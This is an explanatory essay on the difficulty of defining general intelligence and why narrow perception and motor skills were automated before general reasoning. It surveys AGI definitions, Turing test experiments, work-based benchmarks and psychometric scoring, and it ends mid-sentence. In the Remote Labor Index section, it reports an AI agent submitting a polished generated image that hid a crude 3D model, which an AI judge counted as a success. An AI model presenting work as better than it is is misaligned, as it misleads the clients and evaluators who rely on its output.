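# Why general intelligence is hard to define, and why narrow perception and motor skills were automated first

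## The claim and the distinctions it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do tasks that require intelligence in people. Most of its products have been narrow systems, which engineers build or train for one fixed kind of task, such as labelling photographs or playing chess. A general intelligence would handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that does this at about human level or above.

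People who compare general intelligence with narrow perception and motor skills often claim both that nobody can say precisely what general intelligence is and that machines acquired specialised skills of seeing, hearing and moving before they acquired general reasoning. Some thinkers believe the first claim explains the second. They argue that engineers could automate face recognition because they could state exactly what counted as success, which nobody could do for thinking in general. This explanation may be right, but both claims need to be more precise before anyone can test it.

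### A term without an agreed meaning

Several researchers have defined general intelligence exactly, some of them in mathematical notation, so "nobody can say precisely" is too strong if taken literally. But the field has not agreed on any one definition. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, calls AGI "even less well defined than AI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points to dozens of related definitions that are not equivalent, and argues that general intelligence is what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called a contested concept. Rival groups use the term as praise, know that others use it differently, and turn the disagreement to their own advantage. If that is right, more evidence about what machines can do will not settle the matter. Such evidence did not settle it in 2023, when Microsoft researchers wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4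 showed "sparks" of AGI. Both sides largely agreed on what the system could do but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence.

A more radical view is that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in nature. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American this in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Gopnik argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that these can interfere with each other. For example, the changeable minds that let young children learn quickly and flexibly also make them poor long-term planners. On this view, general intelligence is hard to define because there is no such thing to define or build.

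The term has two separate origins. Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace people in almost any part of "industrial or military operations" that needs a human mind. A machine that could run a mine or plan a battle in place of people would meet this standard, whether or not it was conscious. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) quote the definition in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look less practical than it was.

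The people who made the term popular had not read Gubrud. In the early 2000s the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book on broadly capable AI with Cassio Pennachin, under the working title "Real AI". According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel dropped that title because narrow AI is real AI too. Shane Legg, a former colleague, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* puts it at "2002 or so". Goertzel liked the echo of *g*, the statistical factor that summarises how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but he found fault with all three words. He thought that "artificial" suggests such systems are only tools, that no real system is totally general, and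 that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence means.

The term AGI caught on anyway. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that it appealed to researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks, exemplified by Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as a put-down of everyone else. Contrasting AGI with programs like Deep Blue is useful, but it leaves open how broad a system's abilities must be to count as general.

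### How a machine learns a task

Most of the machines discussed in the part about which skills were automated first are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, passes them through layers of simple connected units, and outputs other numbers. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight.

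In a review of the method, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain training using the example of a program that sorts pictures. Engineers collect many photographs, each with a label: house, car, person or pet. The network receives a photograph and produces a score for each label. Before training, the scores are useless. A formula measures the error, which is the distance between these scores and the right ones. The training procedure then calculates whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In 2015 a typical network had hundreds of millions of weights. The procedure repeats this on small batches of pictures until the average error stops falling. Engineers then try the network on a test set of pictures not used in training, to find out whether it can handle new cases or has only memorised the old ones.

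When a neural network learns to recognise cars, its early layers come to respond to edges, and later layers to arrangements of edges and then to parts of objects. Engineers don't design these responses or write down what a car looks like, so a team can build an excellent car recogniser without understanding how recognition works.

A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next word in a text. The text itself contains the answer, so nobody has to label anything. The network comes to represent words by their use. For example, LeCun and colleagues report that "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" end up with very similar internal codes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how current models are trained. In pre-training, developers run the network through billions or trillions of examples of text, and often pictures and sound. In post-training, they reward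 the outputs they want, such as correct solutions in mathematics. The examples range so widely that a single model can summarise a report, translate it and write computer code. This makes it hard to classify AI as narrow or general by its training goal, since predicting the next word is a very narrow goal that produces broad abilities.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the best known in the 2010s. A benchmark score is evidence about the tasks in the benchmark, and any broader conclusion is an inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" because good scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

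### Two distinctions and four kinds of ability

The part about order sets specialised perception and motor skills against general reasoning. Two things differ between them at once. One is breadth, narrow or general. The other is the kind of work, perception and movement on one side and thought on the other. Separating them gives four kinds of ability:

| | Perception or movement | Thought |
|---|---|---|
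| **Narrow** | A face recogniser | A chess program |
| **General** | Seeing in any scene | Reasoning on any subject |

People tend to forget that thought can be narrow. *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* points out that a system that learns Go from the results of its own matches cannot play chess, however well it plays Go. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, in *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), concluded that chess and Go do not require general intelligence after all.

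People overlook general vision just as easily. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that many people thought computer vision was solved because deep learning had become so much better at labelling images. He wrote that this belief was "nowhere near the truth". Labelling a photograph is a fixed task, while general vision requires finding whatever information the situation calls for in any scene.

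The problem with the part about order is that it compares abilities along the table's diagonal, from the face recogniser to reasoning on any subject. A narrow ability is less demanding than a general one, so its earlier arrival is little evidence about perception itself. A fairer comparison sets narrow abilities against each other, and general abilities against each other. Among narrow systems, the chess program came first. Deep Blue won its match fifteen years before the 2012 neural network that almost halved the error rate in recognising objects. That order fits Moravec's paradox, the claim that what people find hard is easy for machines, and vice versa. Among general abilities, the comparison is between seeing in any scene and reasoning on any subject, and the evidence from 2026 is most interesting there.

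The two parts of the claim are connected, because whether perception and movement belong to general intelligence depends on the definition. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Perception is one of them, and so is "generation", which covers speech, text and movement. Under that definition, asking whether perception arrived before general intelligence means comparing a part with its whole. Other definitions leave the body out. Mitchell writes in Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. If so, researchers adjusted the definition to fit the record of what machines could do, and that definition cannot do much to explain the record.

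### Three meanings of "faster"

People also state the claim about order in terms of speed, saying that perception has progressed faster than general intelligence. "Faster" can mean that science understands perception better, that machines are closer to human level in it, or that machines are improving at it more quickly. The claim may be true in some of these senses but not others.

There is a good case that scientists understand perception better than general intelligence. Shevlin and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knows how animals achieve general intelligence, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a reason to expect this when he argued that scientists can study perception in isolation but not thought. But a neural network learns its own features, so a machine's skill is poor evidence that anyone understands the ability. Engineers might reach human level in an ability that nobody understands,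 or fall short in one that psychologists understand well.

How close AI is to human level in a domain is also distinct from how fast it is improving there. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, mathematics contests and science questions, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen and mouse were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, or a lag of about two years at four months per doubling.

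Self-driving, which combines seeing with movement, improved more slowly. Tesla's system took about 20 months to double, compared with about three for mathematics contests, although METR had to use a different method for the driving data. Neither case shows perception or movement improving faster than other skills.

These figures are rough and date from early 2025. Poor visual perception cannot explain all of the computer-use gap, since systems also did badly on a web-browsing benchmark that supplied the page as code instead of as an image. More fundamentally, METR concluded that a time horizon might mean nothing for questions about videos, where longer clips were barely harder than short ones. Without a common scale, some tasks may offer no definite answer to whether perception is improving faster than reasoning. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the organisation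 maintains, still reports similar trends across domains from very different starting levels.

### From common view to open dispute

In the 2010s, the claim that narrow skills were automated first was close to common sense. LeCun and colleagues reported records in image and speech recognition, but left combining such learning with complex reasoning for the future. Four years later, Shevlin and colleagues judged that the most ingenious artificial systems fell dramatically short of the general intelligence of many animals. Stanford University's 2021 AI100 report still classed the main methods of machine learning as narrow AI, though it noted important progress towards more general systems.

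By late 2026, AI's strengths and weaknesses look almost reversed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contrasts recent achievements in mathematics, including computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem (a famous question about the equations of fluid flow), with failures to count coffee mugs in a picture. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

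Models do worse on other tests of vision. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best of six leading models solved 9 of 85 simple visual puzzles (10.6%), such as counting the separate regions in a drawing, while three people averaged 96.1%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested newer models, and all of them failed the same 61.8% of its counting questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at visual tasks by cause. Errors in perceiving what the picture showed made up 53%, errors in inferring what it left out made up 41%, and errors of abstract reasoning made up only 5%.

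Someone who holds the older view can fairly reply that all of this concerns seeing in any scene, and that face recognition was still automated early, however often models miscount mugs. The tests also overrepresent failures. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if some model had already got it wrong, so their exam is better at locating weaknesses than at measuring how common they are. Even so, their five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, while individual people, who saw only the original version of each question, scored 90.8%. When the models also had to be consistent, giving the right answer on all sixteen tries (four at each of four versions of a question), the average for those five dropped to 85.8%.

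## Intelligence defined by the tasks people do

Without a definition of intelligence, researchers can still use people as the standard. In the 1950 article *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, now called the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without knowing which is which, and both try to convince the judge that they are the human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably pick out the person.

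Typing hides the machine's appearance and voice, so only the conversation counts, and it can cover almost any subject. Turing trusted the result because, if nobody can tell the person and the machine apart, it would be inconsistent to call only the person intelligent. The game needs no theory of intelligence because it relies on the judgement people already make about each other when they talk.

Five years later, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month summer study of artificial intelligence by ten people at Dartmouth College. Rapaport reprints the opening of their proposal in *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*. The four researchers wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans", so they too used people as the standard. They also conjectured that every feature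 of intelligence could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it, which suggests they expected their research to produce exact descriptions. For many skills, researchers never found such descriptions, and neural networks learned the skills without them.

### Language models pass the Turing test

For decades no machine passed the Turing test. In a public online experiment, Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 convinced judges it was human in 49.7% of games at best, while real people convinced them in 66%. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, then ran the harder version, in which a judge chatted on a split screen with one person and one AI system for up to five minutes and decided which was human. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers, and analyzed 1,023 games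 with a median length of eight messages.

The experiment tested two language models, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, in two versions each. One version had little more than background information and an instruction to convince the judge that it was human. The other also had a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. For comparison, the experiment included an older model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules.

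| System | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Judges guessing at random would pick the model as the human 50% of the time, so they found GPT-4.5 with its persona more convincing than the actual people. It passed by Turing's rule, and so did LLaMa with the same persona.

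The table also gives the best reasons to doubt that the test measures intelligence. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model any more capable. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system, partly because some judges thought no AI would be so rude. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they decided someone was human because of a gap in that person's knowledge, they were usually right, so a model could fail the test by showing too much knowledge.

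Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine is, and that intelligence is only one part of being humanlike. They do not think the models succeeded through superficial tricks alone, since each had to seem more human than the real person it was compared with. This argument is only partly convincing, because a judge who relies on style must still choose one of the two, and the machine may have the more convincing style.

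In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a question-and-answer article for general readers, McCarthy (2007) described the test as one-sided. A machine that passed should certainly count as intelligent, he wrote, but a machine could be intelligent without knowing enough about people to imitate one. McCarthy had a knowledgeable judge in mind, but the judges in 2025 were ordinary people. Their familiarity with language models made no consistent difference to their accuracy, but the experiment does not show that specialists would also fail, or that people would still be fooled after an hour.

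### McCarthy's missing definition

By 1971, AI had existed as a field for about fifteen years, and outsiders often asked what formal definition of intelligence it used. "Unfortunately, we don't have one," wrote McCarthy (1971) in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence*. Researchers settled for "making computers solve problems that people are called intelligent for solving". McCarthy thought this was good enough for the time being, because computers still couldn't solve many problems that clearly required intelligence in people.

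His own examples show where this working definition goes wrong. The paper opens with things that human intelligence does and that nobody knew how to program, including planning a trip, finding the people in a scene and the positions of their limbs, and recognising someone from a photograph. Nobody is called intelligent for recognising a friend, because almost everyone can do it. A definition based on praise therefore leaves out most of seeing and moving, however hard they are to build.

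The definition also counts too many things as intelligent. Psychologists had used maze learning to measure the intelligence of rats, but McCarthy pointed out that it was easy to write a program that ran mazes better than any rat or human. Few people would call that program especially intelligent. McCarthy argued that this is because it needs very few "intellectual mechanisms", meaning processes such as making plans or splitting a problem into parts. A rat uses the same brain to learn a maze, find food and avoid cats, so learning a maze quickly is evidence of wider abilities in a rat but not in the program.

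In 2007 McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". But he answered "Not yet" to the question of whether a solid definition existed that did not depend on human intelligence. Researchers understood some of the mechanisms of intelligence and not others, so they could not say in general which kinds of computation to call intelligent. For the same reason, he refused to treat intelligence as a yes-or-no matter and would call programs with a few of the mechanisms "somewhat intelligent". If McCarthy was right, the obstacle to a definition is ignorance, which research can remove. Gopnik's view is less hopeful, because it holds that there is no general intelligence to define.

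### The AI effect

In 1971 the AI researcher Donald Michie credited a colleague, B. Raphael, with suggesting that AI is a collective name for the problems people do not yet know how to solve properly by computer. Rapaport includes this in his collection and adds that once people know how to solve a problem, it is no longer AI. This is the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a program can do it. A software engineer quoted in the same collection complained in 1994 that an accepted algorithm becomes "just a boring algorithm". He said people had once considered the on-screen menu an AI technique for understanding language, because a menu is a list of words the computer understands.

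Raphael's suggestion is a reasonable description of a research field, since researchers can choose to work on whatever remains unsolved. But it doesn't work as a standard for deciding whether a machine is intelligent. If a task stops counting once a machine can do it, no machine can ever do a task that counts. Even a machine that could do every task that requires intelligence in people would not qualify.

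Fixing the list of tasks at a date solves this problem. The Dartmouth proposal's phrase "now reserved for humans" can be read as meaning the problems that only people could solve in 1955. Machines can complete a fixed list, and they have since solved many of those problems. But engineers can also complete it by writing a separate program for each task, each as narrow as the maze program.

### Was dropping chess moving the goalposts?

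Chess is the usual example of the AI effect. People had long considered playing chess well a sign of high intelligence, but after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, many decided that it did not require much intelligence. AI researchers have often complained that critics change the standard for intelligence once a machine meets it.

McCarthy has a good defence against that charge, because he stated his objection in 1971, 26 years before the match, when the best chess program played at the level of a middling club player. He wrote that no chess program made plans "worthy of the name" and that programs wasted most of their time on moves any human player could dismiss. He wanted to study chess for the mechanisms it would reveal, as geneticists study fruit flies. He later wrote that programs reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and that beating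 a world champion this way required examining 200 million positions a second. On this view, Deep Blue showed that a machine could win at chess without most of what people use to play it.

However, critics can use this defence against any success. McCarthy himself noticed that an intellectual mechanism usually seems obvious once somebody has discovered it. If so, solved tasks will usually seem to have needed only something simple.

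In 1971 McCarthy thought straightforward look-ahead was useless in Go because a typical position allows more than a hundred moves. He expected a good program to need the human skill of analysing a position in parts. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo later beat the best players with the help of neural networks, so look-ahead alone doesn't explain its success. Shevlin and colleagues still ruled out Go, like chess, as a sign of general intelligence. Narrowness is a better reason to rule out both games than brute force, because both AlphaGo and Deep Blue are narrow, however they work inside.

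People dropped chess as a test of intelligence mostly because they learned that a machine could beat the world champion without being able to think about other things. Before 1997 it was reasonable to guess otherwise, since every human champion can. Saying that chess programs lack breadth and then discounting breadth when a machine has it would be moving the goalposts. The main objection to the Turing test is also much older than the result, since the philosopher Gunderson had questioned the reliability of human judges by 1964. People who raised that objection before a machine passed the test in 2025 can consistently dismiss the result, but those who accepted the test until then owe an explanation for rejecting it now.

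### Work as the standard

Companies that build AI tend to define general intelligence by the tasks people pay for rather than the ones they admire. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Scientific American, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires breadth, so a chess program falls far short of it. The fact that an employer pays for a task is also better evidence of the task's importance than anyone's opinion about what takes intelligence.

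The definition is still loose. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and these give different answers. The word "valuable" brings back the AI effect in another form, because the price of work usually falls when machines take it over. Before electronic calculators, companies paid people to do arithmetic all day, which hardly anyone would do now. A list of valuable work at current prices therefore keeps losing the items that machines can do. Anyone measuring progress by this definition has to fix both the list and the prices at some date.

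Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, tried to be more exact in a 2023 paper called *Levels of AGI*. They graded systems by performance:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
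| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The Google DeepMind researchers applied the scale separately to narrow and general systems. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of the table that lists Deep Blue and AlphaGo as Virtuoso narrow systems and Virtuoso AGI as not yet achieved. Deep Blue therefore gets full credit for how well it plays chess but none for breadth. The researchers classed ChatGPT and a few other language models as Emerging AGI.

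But the paper did not specify which tasks to test, how many of them a system must master to count as general, or how to establish the human level of skill. Scientific American lists these as unresolved questions, and the number of tasks is the most serious. Without it, the definition cannot separate narrow systems from general ones, which a definition of general intelligence should do.

Percentiles cause a further problem for perception. They work well for chess, where skilled adults differ enormously. But nearly every adult can correctly count the mugs in a picture, so the 50th and 99th percentiles are almost the same, and a few mistakes move a machine from near the top of the scale to near the bottom. Burnell and colleagues later tried to settle what to test with their ten faculties.

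### A definition with money attached

For several years the meaning of AGI had direct financial consequences. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, a major shareholder, required OpenAI to share its revenue until it achieved AGI, so the contract needed a definition of AGI and a process for deciding when OpenAI had reached it. Willison (2026) quotes a joint statement from February 27, 2026, in which the companies said the definition and the process remained unchanged.

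Two months later, on April 27, they announced different terms. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies can now obtain one too. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison, a software developer who follows the industry, took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. The analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) agreed, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* gives the same interpretation.

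Under the old terms, OpenAI stood to save money if AGI came early, and Microsoft stood to gain if it came late. Because their interests conflicted, they needed very clear terms, and a calendar date is much clearer than "AGI". But the lack of a clear definition was not necessarily why they dropped the clause. The new agreement also let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, which mattered a great deal because it had just made a large deal with Amazon.

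### Does physical work count?

OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" does not exclude building houses, nursing or cooking. Older descriptions of general machine intelligence routinely included physical tasks. In 1970 Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and also "grease a car". Another informal standard, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. But *Levels of AGI* counts only nonphysical tasks, and Mitchell told Scientific American that AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an Internet connection.

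A system that did every desk job better than people, but had no robot body, would do "most" economically valuable work only if physical work made up less than half of the total. Whether it was AGI would then depend on a labour statistic. The same software could qualify in a rich country with mostly office work and fail in a country where most people farm. It could also qualify if work were measured by wages but fail if it were measured by hours. This is a strange result for a definition of intelligence, because the machine itself would be the same in each case.

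Excluding physical work from the definition avoids that result, but a machine could then count as generally intelligent without being able to make coffee. Its arrival would not be evidence that machines had mastered movement. People who forecast AGI need to say which definition they mean, since only the one that includes physical work requires capable robots.

### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure the desk-work version. Its creators bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers and added some projects from elsewhere. After filtering, 240 projects remained in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, game development, audio production and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and a human professional's finished work. The median project took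 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average was 28.9 hours and about $630.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI succeeds. Because the projects and their original prices are fixed, the index is not affected when work loses its value once machines can do it.

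In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. It earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found that 45.6% of all the agents' submissions were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete. One video, for example, ran eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. Most of the successes were in audio, images, writing and simple data work.

By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The models had improved, but the testers had also improved the harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to act. Agents now had more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. On November 9, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude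 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3%. The results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists 17.9% for the previous version and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In thirteen months the best result rose from one project in forty to about two in five.

This is fast progress, but the 41.3% applies only to the work in the index, which excludes physical labour, as well as tutoring, project management and anything else that requires dealing with a client or a team. Mazeika and colleagues say that even an AI with a perfect score might do worse than people at the excluded work. The index also sets a lower standard than OpenAI's charter, because an AI only has to match one professional, while the charter's definition requires it to outperform people.

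Tasks that don't require a body can still require perception. Many of the failures in 2025 came from agents that could not check their work by looking at it or listening to it, especially in architecture and game development. In the mid-2026 results, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom redesign made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and malformed. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tested as a replacement for human evaluators put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.25%. Catching such fakes requires opening the 3D file and inspecting it, and the AI judge was weak at the same computer skills as the AI workers.

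The results are also evidence against measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a person, as METR's time horizon does. Success rates on the index did not fall as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a video game in real time, which skilled people do quickly. Because the automation rate averages over such different tasks, two systems with the same rate might be good at quite different jobs.

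A high enough score might show general intelligence, or it might only be the maze program again on a larger scale. Mazeika and colleagues argue that it could show general intelligence, using the calculator as a comparison. When the calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, they retrained for other work that it could not do. An AI that could do all current remote work, without being fitted to those particular jobs, would probably have the general skills to do the new jobs people moved into. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the AI not having been fitted to the existing jobs. The index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private partly for this reason. This stops an AI from memorising the answers, but it does not show how the AI would cope with a kind of work that does not exist yet.

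## Intelligence defined by human test scores

Employers face a similar problem when they want to predict how someone will do in a job they have never tried. Mental tests give them some help. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed *g*, a common factor in mental test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) lists job performance, education and health among the things that *g* predicts. Some AI researchers now draw on this research to define AGI.

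### From correlations to g

Suppose a thousand adults take four tests: reasoning puzzles, vocabulary, mental rotation (picturing a shape from another angle) and digit recall (repeating a list of numbers). For each pair of tests, a psychologist calculates a correlation, which is 0 if people's scores on the two tests are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step. These results are invented:

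| | Puzzles | Vocabulary | Rotation | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Puzzles** | 1 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| **Vocabulary** | 0.72 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| **Rotation** | 0.54 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.30 |
| **Digits** | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 |

The six correlations between different tests are all positive. Their average of 0.48 is realistic, since *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the usual average for people is 0.45 to 0.50.

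Factor analysis is a method of finding a few unseen quantities that could have produced such a table of correlations. Here one quantity, called *g*, is enough. Each test's correlation with *g* is called its loading, and the loadings are 0.9 for the puzzles, 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.6 for rotation and 0.5 for digit recall. Multiplying two tests' loadings gives the correlation between those tests, which is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for puzzles and vocabulary and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for rotation and digit recall. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in that test's scores that *g* accounts for, which is 81% for the puzzles but only 25% for digit recall. The average share across the four tests is about 52%, compared with 40% to 50% in most real samples.

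In real tables, two vocabulary tests correlate more strongly than their loadings predict, because they have more in common than *g*. Psychologists use these leftover correlations to identify more specific abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges abilities in three levels. The top level is *g*, the middle level has about 16 broad abilities, such as visual processing and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), and the bottom level has more than 80 narrow ones. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this model.

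These correlations describe how people differ from each other. If everyone in the sample gained ten points on every test, no correlation in the table would change. A group of geniuses with identical scores would have no *g*, because there would be no differences to correlate. Psychologists therefore use "general intelligence" to mean a pattern across many people, while AI researchers usually mean a high level of ability in one system. Gignac has argued elsewhere that AGI should refer to the pattern, which weak systems can show as well as strong ones, but hardly anyone in AI uses the term that way.

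### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities, but not the level required, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. It counts a system as AGI if it equals or beats a "well-educated adult" in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each one. The paper's 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the model; Gary Marcus, an AI critic; and Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2015 review of neural networks.

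The scheme has ten domains worth ten points each, and a system that scored all 100 points would count as AGI. Each domain covers several narrower abilities, with sample tasks. For reasoning, one task is to plan a trip to three cities around the available flights and a meeting with a friend. For memory storage, a system might have to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
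|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 lost all ten points for memory storage because it does not change after training, so it retains nothing it learns during use. It lost six more for retrieval, including four for stating falsehoods as facts. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that GPT-5 stated falsehoods on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of very specific factual questions that models answer without the internet. They expect ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps but think memory storage will need a breakthrough.

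Weak perception lowered GPT-5's score in more than the visual and auditory domains. GPT-5 lost ten points in those two and another six in working memory. All six involved images, sounds or combinations of the two, since it had full marks for remembering text. Weak perception therefore accounts for at least 16 of the 43 lost points. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that it also explains most of the loss in reasoning, because the best models did 15 to 40 points better on a visual pattern test when someone described the patterns to them in words.

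The table also gives some evidence about which abilities came first. GPT-4 scored eight points for general knowledge when it scored none for seeing or hearing. These zeros are weak evidence about how hard seeing and hearing are, because OpenAI had built the version that Hendrycks and colleagues scored without any way to take in pictures or sound.

### Scores for 2026 models

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Their definition lists tasks but no fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model by hand, though different graders may reach different totals.

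A current score would have been useful in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition or a test. The society compared Astra's results with many tests that researchers had proposed, and found that nobody had directly tested the model on some of the abilities in question.

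Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a single capability index that covers newer models. It rises from 126 for GPT-4 to 162 for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. But the index uses a different scale that can't be converted into points out of 100.

Much of the progress since GPT-5 would not raise the AGI score. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, would add no points. Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, 39 are in perception, memory and speed.

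Hendrycks and colleagues describe the abilities of current models as "jagged", meaning far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. Their score captures only the low points, because each domain counts for at most ten.

### What an average leaves out

If System A scores 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth, and System B scores 90% in all ten, both average 90%. An employer could still easily tell them apart. If System A's zero is for memory storage, it could answer almost any question but would start every conversation knowing nothing about the last one. System B would be slightly below standard at everything.

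Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn that their own total score can mislead, and recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside it. Khoja, one of the 33 authors, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, but a model could reach 95% with only half marks for memory storage.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a formula that penalises imbalance. If the domain scores are *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the generalised mean is

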